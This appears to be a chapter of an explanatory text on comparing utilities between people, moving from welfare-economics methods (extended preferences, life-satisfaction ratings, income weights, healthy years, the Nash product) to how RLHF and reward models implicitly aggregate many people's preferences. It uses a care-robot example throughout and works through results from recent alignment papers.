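The planner in Harsanyi's thought experiment compared being Ana with no visit to being Ben with an hour. Philosophers and economists call such rankings extended preferences because they cover who one is as well as what happens. These preferences produce a common scale directly. For the first observer, going from no visit to a whole hour added 0.3 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, so one of Ben's original units was worth about 1.67 of Ana's. The second observer's rate was about 2.17, so she gave Ben the whole hour.

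If observers have different extended preferences, the robot must choose whose to use. Harsanyi hoped that it would not have to, because observers who knew the psychological laws behind people's preferences would all agree. Broome has objected that the cause of a preference is not the same as its object. Suppose that one observer values independence and would rather be Ana, and another values perseverance and would rather be Ben. Even if their upbringings fully explain the disagreement, the observers would still disagree after hearing the explanation.

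The residents' own tastes can't settle it either, because they don't rank Ana's afternoons against Ben's. To compare them, the observer has to use her own idea of a good life or defend a theory of well-being. A designer could still make some use of extended preferences by consulting many observers and acting only where they agree. For example, nearly all of them would presumably rather be Ana without a cushion than Ben with a broken hip.

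### Answers from 0 to 10

Survey researchers use a more direct method. They ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and treat each point as the same amount of satisfaction for everyone. Ng observes that economists accept comparisons between people more readily when they talk about happiness than when they talk about utility. Since 2021, British government guidance has allowed departments to use these ratings to value policies, with one point for one person for one year as the unit.

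A single hour is unlikely to change how Ana rates her life, but a month of regular visits might. Suppose visits would raise her answer from 7 to 8 and Ben's from 3 to 5. The robot should then visit Ben, provided that a point covers the same amount of satisfaction for both of them. It wouldn't matter if Ana always answered a point too low, since her answer would still go up by one. But if one of her points covers twice as much satisfaction as one of his, they would gain equally.

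The evidence on whether people use the scale in the same way is mixed. In 2023, the economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues asked people to rate things that were the same for all of them, such as a short description of somebody's life. The ratings differed substantially, partly along demographic lines. Correcting for this changed some standard findings about well-being but not others. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald had reported in 2022 that people's ratings of their feelings predict whether they will leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and that the relationship is nearly linear. So, at least on average, the ratings reflect the size of differences in feeling as well as their order.

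An average over thousands of people may be good enough for a government comparing two policies, if the people affected by each are similar, but it is much weaker evidence about two particular residents. The staff could ask Ana and Ben to rate the same described lives and adjust their answers accordingly, but this assumes that both see those lives the same way. Ben has learned to expect little, so he might call a life comfortable that Ana would call bleak.

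### Weighted dollars and healthy years

Governments more often measure benefits in money, which counts a dollar equally whoever receives it. To allow for diminishing marginal utility, an economist can multiply each person's willingness to pay by

(reference income / person's income)^η

where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At η = 0, all dollars count the same, and at η = 1 the weights match Bernoulli's logarithm, applied to income. The British Treasury's guidance has used 1.3.

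Suppose Ana has an income of $40,000 and would pay $6 for the robot's hour, while Ben has $10,000 and would pay $2. With a reference income of $20,000,

η = 0: Ana 6, Ben 2

η = 0.5: Ana 4.24, Ben 2.83

η = 1: Ana 3, Ben 4

The robot should go to Ben if η is above about 0.79. Researchers can estimate η from people's choices between risks, from their saving or from surveys, but none of these sources compares what a dollar is worth to one person with what it is worth to another. The weights also assume that everyone with the same income gets the same benefit from a dollar. If Ben's illness is expensive, a dollar may matter more to him than to a healthy man who is equally poor.

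Peitler and Schlag apply their 0-to-1 rule to a problem that economists usually analyze in dollars. A company sells its product to equal numbers of students and adults. If the law allows different prices, it charges students $20 and adults $35; otherwise, it charges everyone $30. Economists measure the benefit to buyers by how much more they would have paid than they did.

| | Separate prices | One price |
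|---|---|---|
| Students' benefit | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' benefit | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Students, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A single price gives buyers $11,250 more in total than separate prices do. But separate prices are better on the 0-to-1 scale, where 1 means getting the product at cost, because under a single price the students lose a larger share of their possible benefit than the adults gain. Using this scale helps the students if they offer less because they are poor. But it helps them just as much if they have plenty of money and don't much want the product, which is harder to justify.

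Health economists often measure benefits in healthy years instead of money. They give a year of full health the value 1 and being dead the value 0, and add up the values over time. If somebody is indifferent between ten years with severe pain and six healthy years, a year with that pain gets 0.6. Relieving it completely for five years is then worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 healthy years, whoever the patient is. This resembles the 0-to-1 rule, but both ends of the scale are fixed, so a noisy alarm can't stretch it.

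The scale treats full health as equally valuable to everyone, which is a decent principle for a health service but a strange claim about well-being, since healthy people can be miserable. It also unfairly counts against people who are already worse off. If Ben's pain can't be treated, keeping him alive for another year is worth 0.6, while doing the same for a healthy Ana is worth 1, so a robot that could save only one of them would save Ana. Healthy years can't help decide how to use the free hour, because a pleasant visit doesn't measurably improve anyone's health.

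### Multiplying instead of adding

All of these proposals try to find a rate of exchange between Ana's units and Ben's. Nash's formula from bargaining theory doesn't need one, and some theorists use it to rank outcomes for a group. The robot takes each resident's gain over a fixed starting point and multiplies the gains together. If it stays on its charger unless somebody decides otherwise, both residents start at 0:

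A: 1 × 0 = 0

C: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

B: 0 × 1 = 0

The robot splits the hour. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, C scores 4.2 and the others still score 0, so the robot still splits it. When the robot maximized the sum, the same change led it to give Ben the whole hour.

The designer must still choose the starting point. Suppose that the robot tests the alarm unless somebody decides otherwise. Ana then starts at −4, so her gains are 5 from A, 4.6 from C and 4 from B:

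A: 5 × 0 = 0

C: 4.6 × 0.7 = 3.22

B: 4 × 1 = 4

Now Ben gets the hour, because Ana already gains so much from not hearing the alarm. A robot that added utilities would still split the hour.

Unlike the sum, the product can also rank a lottery above each of its possible outcomes. A fair draw between A and B gives each resident an expected gain of 0.5 over the charger, so its product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the product for either A or B is 0. Peitler and Schlag use an example of this kind to prove that no planner who obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can always agree with Nash's solution. They count this against the solution, but Diamond might disagree, since he wanted to toss a coin for the concert ticket.

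It is less attractive on the wet floor. Suppose that the starting point is the robot doing nothing, so that Ana has no cushion and Ben breaks his hip. If the robot draws lots and fetches the cushion with probability p, Ana's expected gain is 0.001p and Ben's is 1 − p. The product is

0.001p × (1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, so the robot should toss a coin between a cushion and a broken hip. The 0.001 makes no difference because changing the units doesn't change which p maximizes the product, even though the choice should depend on the units here.

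### Which rule do people prefer?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose between health policies on which the sum and the product disagree. In one scenario, three groups of equal size would save these amounts on a medical visit:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
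| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. Some participants saw charts in which the area or volume of a shape showed a proposal's sum or product, and others saw only the numbers. Each version of the experiment produced 216 answers to scenarios where the rules disagreed. Depending on the version, 116 to 165 answers matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. Guessing would have produced about 72 matches for each.

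The result was clear, but it may have less to do with multiplying than it seems. Participants had to pick the "best compromise", a phrase that suggests giving everybody something. They may also have thought that a second $50 is worth less to a person than the first. Multiplying amounts ranks proposals exactly as adding their logarithms does, so a utilitarian who agreed with Bernoulli could have given the same answers. The researchers also tested a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. Whenever the two rules favored different proposals, participants chose the one with the higher product. That counts against one simple account of their dislike of inequality, but not against the idea that each extra dollar is worth less to a person.

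The group who saw only numbers may not have understood the task well. When both rules favoured the same proposal, they chose it 56 times out of 132, compared with 44 expected from guessing. Participants who saw charts chose it 85 to 100 times.

The experiment also doesn't show that people want a rule without units. Moore and colleagues gave every group's gains in the same unit (dollars, days or years), so participants could compare them directly. The starting point matters here too. If each person already has $1,000 and we multiply total wealth instead of savings, the second proposal scores 1,001 × 1,101 × 1,101, or about 1.213 billion, and the third scores 1,051³, or about 1.161 billion, so the product favours the same proposal as the sum.

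### Units that different people can share

Luce and Raiffa said there was no "outside thing" that two people could both measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, set out to construct one. Their unit is a kind of change that can be made in larger or smaller amounts. Write φₜ(x) for situation x after t units of the change. Ana's and Ben's utilities are comparable if the same change satisfies

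u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for both of them, in every situation where it is possible. The simplest case is money when everyone's utility is quasi-linear, because an extra t dollars then adds t to each person's utility. But the change needn't involve any physical good. It only has to be something that everyone wants more of and that never reverses anybody's preference when it is added equally to two situations.

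For the free hour, the change could be a shift of probability from a fair draw for the whole hour to the split hour. Both residents like this, since the draw is worth 0.5 to each of them and the split hour is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben. On the original scales, Ana gains 0.1 from a complete shift and Ben gains 0.2. If this change is the unit, those gains are equal by definition. One of Ben's original units is then worth half of one of Ana's, and the totals in her units are

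A: 1

C: 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95

B: 0.5

Ana gets the whole hour. But we could equally well have started from an uneven draw, with a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of B. Replacing that draw with the split hour gains Ana 0.25 and Ben 0.05, so one of Ben's units is worth five of Ana's:

A: 1

C: 0.6 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1

B: 5

With this unit, Ben gets the hour. Both units satisfy every condition. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that several units may be available and that one must then be chosen on economic or moral grounds. They also say they don't claim to measure what people actually feel. A designer can use their theory to check whether her comparisons could all be in one unit, but not to determine which unit is right.

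It does rule some comparisons out. If Edith and Ana had the same preferences between gambles, and a designer squared the expected utilities of Edith's gambles but not Ana's, the two scales couldn't share a unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's utilities do share a unit, a planner who uses only comparisons in that unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must add the utilities with equal weights. Earlier theorists had proved much the same by assuming that units were comparable.

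They then apply the theory to people who choose between gambles on sums of money and who all obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Several familiar rules turn out to be sums in different units:

| Change that counts equally for everyone | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| A fixed shift of probability that everyone likes | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the shift |
| A fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best | The 0-to-1 rule |
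| The same percentage increase in utility above the worst prize | The Nash product |

The last row works because equal percentage increases become equal steps when we take logarithms, and adding logarithms ranks outcomes as multiplying does. The middle row requires everyone to agree on the best and worst prizes. They do for money, but Ana's best option is Ben's worst. (If the home could borrow a second robot, so that both residents had a whole hour, they would agree that this was best and that no visit for anyone was worst.)

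If people's preferences are varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones possible. This partly answers Sen and Weymark, who asked why anyone should add von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities instead of, say, their squares. In such a group, squares can't share a unit but logarithms can, so the designer still has to choose the weights and decide between adding utilities and multiplying them.

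### Two taxes

Caradonna and Raines also use their theory to question a common way of comparing taxes. In their example, there are three households and two goods, and the government can tax either good. Here it is in dollars, with each tax raising $10:

| | Income | Spending on good 1 | Loss if good 1 is taxed | Loss if good 2 is taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | $1,000 | $200 | $0.87 | $4.71 |
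| Household 2 | $1,000 | $500 | $2.17 | $2.94 |
| Household 3 | $2,000 | $1,600 | $6.96 | $2.35 |

Their unit is a percentage increase in everything a household buys, which makes each loss a percentage of income. The losses add up to 0.65 percentage points for the tax on good 1 and 0.88 for the tax on good 2, so the government should tax good 1, which household 3 mostly pays for.

Economists often use a money metric instead. They fix a set of reference prices and ask how much money each household would need, at those prices, to be as well off as it is now. In the example, good 1 costs twice as much as good 2 at the reference prices. A dollar lost today counts as $1.11 for household 1, $1.33 for household 2 and $1.67 for household 3, which buys the most of good 1. The losses total $15.46 for the tax on good 1 and $13.07 for the tax on good 2, so on this scale the government should tax good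 2 rather than good 1.

Caradonna and Raines prove that the money metrics in this example can't share any unit, even though they are all in dollars at the same prices, and call the sum of these metrics incoherent. This is a good reason to distrust the sum but a weaker reason to tax good 1, because the other ranking depends on treating a 1% loss as equally bad for a household with $2,000 and one with $1,000. Someone who thought every dollar lost at today's prices was equally bad would be indifferent between the two taxes, since both cost the households $10.

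## What happens when a machine learns one utility from many people?

Anyone who uses one of these common scales has to state how one person's unit compares with another's. Developers who train AI systems on many people's judgments usually don't state this, although their systems still end up with a single utility function. An early proposal stated the comparison explicitly.

The computer scientist Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first put online in 2014, describes a very powerful AI system that would build a detailed model of every person. To evaluate a possible future, it would let each modelled person explore that future and ask her for a value between 0 and 1. It would then take the average over all N people:

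u(future) = (1/N) Σ uᵢ(future)

Hibbard admits that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values". He defends the average by arguing that a system that can't combine people's values has to serve one person's, which would make that person a dictator. He compares the limits of 0 and 1 to the principle of "one person, one vote". He also expects averaging over many people to smooth out inconsistencies in individual answers.

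The comparison with voting isn't quite right, because nobody has to use the whole range. Suppose Ana gives 1 to getting the robot's hour herself and 0 to Ben's getting it, while Ben gives 0.6 to getting it himself and 0.4 to Ana's getting it. The average is 0.7 for giving Ana the hour and 0.3 for giving it to Ben, so Ana gets it. The 0-to-1 rule would have stretched Ben's answers to 1 and 0, producing a tie. In a later version, Hibbard gives more weight to improving low values than high ones, which also assumes that a 0.2 from Ana and a 0.2 from Ben describe equally bad futures. But readers can at least see in his equations where he adds people's values together.

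### Fitting one score to everybody's choices

That place is harder to find in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train language models on people's judgments. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works:

1. People read a prompt and two answers, and pick the better answer.
2. The developers pool everyone's choices and ignore who made them.
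3. A program gives every answer y a score r(y), and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict that people will pick y over z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)).
4. It adjusts the scores to minimise the same loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used for pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, added up over all the choices.
5. The developers train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

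Suppose seven people out of ten prefer y to z. The best fit makes σ(r(y) − r(z)) equal to 0.7, so y scores ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 more than z. A single person who picked y seven times out of ten would produce the same gap. The formula makes sense for her, because her wavering suggests the answers are nearly equally good. But if the ten people never waver, the formula turns their disagreement into a small difference in quality.

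When the developers pool the choices, they implicitly compare utilities between people. Each choice adds one term to the loss, whether the person barely noticed the difference between the options or cared about it more than anything else. The program therefore counts Ana's preference and Ben's equally, although nobody has judged them to be equally strong.

Researchers who study this problem usually give each person a separate utility function but assume everyone chooses by the same formula with the same β. With β = 1, a unit of utility is the difference at which anyone picks the better option 73% of the time. This unit resembles Edgeworth's and has a similar fault. Ana may choose more consistently than Ben because she reads more carefully, not because she cares more.

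### Five people and three colours

If the program can give each option any score, and people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people's favourite colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats green by 5 to 0, blue beats red by 3 to 2, and blue beats green by 3 to 2:

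Red: 5 + 2 = 7

Blue: 3 + 3 = 6

Green: 0 + 2 = 2

Halpern and colleagues prove that the scores must rank the options in the same order as their wins. At the best fit, the formula predicts each option's actual number of wins, because otherwise a small change to the option's score would reduce the loss. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the option with more wins has the higher score. For the five people, the best fit gives red 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24. It predicts that people will pick red over blue 58% of the time, although three of the five prefer blue.

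Blue is the majority's favourite, so it would beat either of the others in a vote. Red comes out ahead only because everybody prefers it to green. Without green, blue would have won by 3 to 2. Language models make this problem worse because they can word the same answer in many ways. Adding a second, nearly identical green would raise red's lead over blue from 1 to 3. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers must then decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-copies.

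According to the same survey, the developers of many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, and treat the size of the majority as noise. This changes the winner to blue, because the options are then ranked by the number of majority votes they win, which is two for blue, one for red and none for green.

A utilitarian can't tell from the rankings which colour should win. Suppose the five are residents choosing a colour for the common room, and we scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1:

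| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two who like red best | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each of the other three, if red is a close second | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total in that case | 4.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Each of the other three, if red is a distant second | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total in that case | 2.3 | 1 | 3 |

As with Whitfill and Slocum's two developers, the rankings are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings must be wrong in one of them. Red has the larger sum if the three residents value it at more than a third. The Borda count is also a sum of utilities, with everyone's first choice worth 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0, so red gets 3.5, blue 3 and green 1. Developers who fit one score to everybody's choices are in effect using the 0-to-1 rule and assuming that everyone's ranks are evenly spaced.

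### How much utility can the method lose?

Real people don't always choose the same way, and how often they waver carries some information about the strength of their preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can still lose. They define a method's distortion as

best achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

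for whichever population makes this ratio largest, given unlimited comparisons. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β.

If the model always gives the answer with the highest Borda count, its distortion is at most

((β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

At β = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. The bound is about 6.4, so the model achieves at least 16% of the best possible average. At β = 1, the bound is 1.17, so the model achieves at least 85% of it. People who choose less consistently reveal more about how strong their preferences are, because the frequency of their choices is nearly proportional to that strength.

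Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5, and a fifth of the population assigns utility 1 to one special answer and 0 to all the others. Everyone else assigns 0 to the special answer and 0.1 to the others. People's choices between any two answers then split almost evenly, so no method can pick out the special answer, although its average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08. With a refined version of this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at β = 5 when there are many answers. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains the model to give a random mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, achieves this limit. For the five people and their colours, the model would always answer blue.

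Standard training can do much worse once the developers limit how far the model may move from where it started. In the paper's example, there are three possible answers. The starting model almost never gives the majority's favourite, and the limit keeps it rare, so in practice the model has to choose between an answer that most people like a little and one that only a tiny minority wants. Most of the comparisons involve the majority's favourite, so the scores of the other two depend on how often each beats it, and the minority's answer can score higher. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with β, and for some ways of pairing answers it has no upper bound. The example requires that most comparisons involve an answer the starting model hardly ever gives, and the paper does not establish how bad standard training can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself.

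These results also depend on where each person's zero point is set. The paper points out that limits of 0 and 1 are weaker than the usual normalisations, since nobody's utilities have to span the whole range. But a ratio of averages depends on a zero point, and choices don't reveal one. If the utilities in the example with the special answer ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, everybody would make the same choices, but the averages would be 1.20 and 1.08, and their ratio would drop from 2.5 to 1.1. A distortion of 6.4 is therefore as alarming as it sounds only if an answer with a utility of 0 is worth nothing to the person.

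### When a few people care a lot

Suppose seven residents would each gain 1 unit from having the television on in the evening, and three would each lose 10. The total is 7 − 30 = −23, so the television should stay off. With β = 1, the share of choices in favour of the television is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−10) ≈ 0.51

The program therefore scores the television above silence, and would still do so if the three lost 1,000 units each. The example is adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which shows that, under certain statistical conditions, the standard fit produces an average of people's utilities that gives more weight to less decided people. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is her probability of picking one of the two answers. It would be 0.25 for someone always evenly torn, and about 0.01 for someone always 99% sure. A utilitarian would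 want their weights to be equal.

Their alternative, the sign estimator, chooses the scores that most often put the winner above the loser, ignoring the size of the gap. The resulting ranking matches the majority preference on each pair, as far as a single ranking can. Aouad and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every person 3 units above it, another is 3 units below.

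The residents with the television aren't spread symmetrically. Since 51% of the choices favour the television, a robot using the sign estimator would also turn it on, so the estimator doesn't fix the kind of case that best shows what is wrong with the standard fit. The robot would also paint the common room blue whether red was a close second or a distant one.

The sign estimator did better in an experiment with 200 simulated people. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's survey answers, and had it estimate how likely each person would be to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. They used the estimates to fit a utility function for each simulated person, and treated the average of these functions as the truth. Each function is a direction in a space of features, so they could measure errors as angles, with 0° for a perfect match and 90° for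 no relation. The sign estimator reduced the error from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs on which the scores contradicted the average from 12% or 13% to about 8%.

The simulated people's utilities weren't symmetric either, which suggests the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But calculating the true average in this experiment already requires assuming that everyone's units are equal. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify aiming for the average, although the theorem also allows any other positive weights.

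Asking people for more information would help, because one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the different types of preference, under some assumptions, and that response times also carry information about the strength of preferences. The prices that Whitfill and Slocum collected are another source of information. None of these measures alone gives a common unit, since Ana may answer faster than Ben, or offer more money, for reasons unrelated to how much she cares.

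### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

When each answer can have any score, an answer that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. But a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the answers, and a change to one score changes others. In 2024, Ge and co-authors showed that a reward model that takes a weighted sum of features can then score one answer above another even though everyone prefers the other. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, simplify the problem to a single person. In the following version of their example, Ana compares three afternoons that differ in company and music, and a unit of music is worth twice as much to her as a unit of company:

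| | Company, compared with usual | Music, compared with usual | Ana's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Usual afternoon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radio | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The program can choose only two weights, one for company and one for music, and their squares must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve the visit, which differs from the other afternoons mainly in company. The program minimizes the loss by giving company a weight of 0.998 and music 0.055. The radio then scores below the usual afternoon, although the only person the program learned from prefers the radio.

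The restriction on the weights is artificial here, but disagreement between people can have the same effect. Large weights make the model confident, and confidence worsens the fit wherever somebody disagrees, so the best-fitting weights are small.

A more flexible reward model can still reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for models that use polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. Their proofs use answers constructed to defeat each kind of model, so they don't show that reversals are common. They also prove that, under some further assumptions, a weighted sum of features respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons are spread evenly in all directions. Developers might therefore prevent reversals by carefully choosing which pairs of answers to compare, though the scores could still contradict a majority.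 The paper applies its results mainly to written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which it treats as the voters. Unanimity is rare among thousands of people but can easily occur among a few principles.

To prevent reversals, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, adjust each answer's score separately and look for the smallest total adjustment that respects every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as a consistent ranking allows. These adjustments exist only for answers in the data, so they don't help with new ones. The researchers therefore also train an ordinary weighted sum with a penalty for each preference it reverses. On a dataset of real people's preferences, it had 16.12% fewer violations than the standard fit, so most of them remained.

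For a utilitarian, reversing a unanimous preference is a worse error than weighing people's utilities against each other at a doubtful rate. If everyone prefers the radio, it has the larger sum of utilities whatever positive weights the designer gives people. A reward model that ranks the radio lower therefore isn't adding up those people's utilities on any scale.

### Whose choices count for most?

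Suppose the care robot learns from the residents' judgments, and that Ana makes 90 of every 100 while Ben, who is often in pain, makes the other 10. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model trained on pooled choices gives each person the same average utility as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery draws one of the people who judged such questions, with a chance equal to that person's share of the judgments, and chooses as that person would. The result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and that the questions in use are like those in training. Under these assumptions, the robot serves the residents, on average, as if Ana decided nine questions out of ten and Ben decided one.

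The result holds for all the questions taken together, not for each one. A person drawn at random from the five with favourite colours would pick red over blue 40% of the time and red over green 100% of the time. The fitted scores predict 58% and 82%. Both pairs add up to 140%, so red wins equally often overall.

In the lottery, a person's chance of deciding doesn't depend on how much she cares about the question. A majority with weak preferences can therefore outweigh a minority with strong ones, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, there is no limit to how far the result can fall below the best possible sum of utilities. In four datasets of people's actual choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers, a lottery that gave everyone an equal chance lost only a limited part of the best sum. But among the 2,387 people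 who had judged language models' answers, both the standard method and maximising the sum of utilities left some worse off than if the model had chosen at random, so better measurement alone wouldn't have protected them.

The researchers show how a designer could set a floor below which nobody's utility may fall. The model still maximises a weighted sum, but gives extra weight to people who would otherwise end up below the floor. In the data on language models' answers, a stricter floor lowered the average, mostly because protecting a few people meant large losses for everyone else. A designer who only requires that nobody be worse off than under random choice can compare each resident's outcome with what that resident would get under random choice, so she doesn't have to compare Ana with Ben. She does have to compare them to decide whether protecting Ben is worth the loss to Ana.
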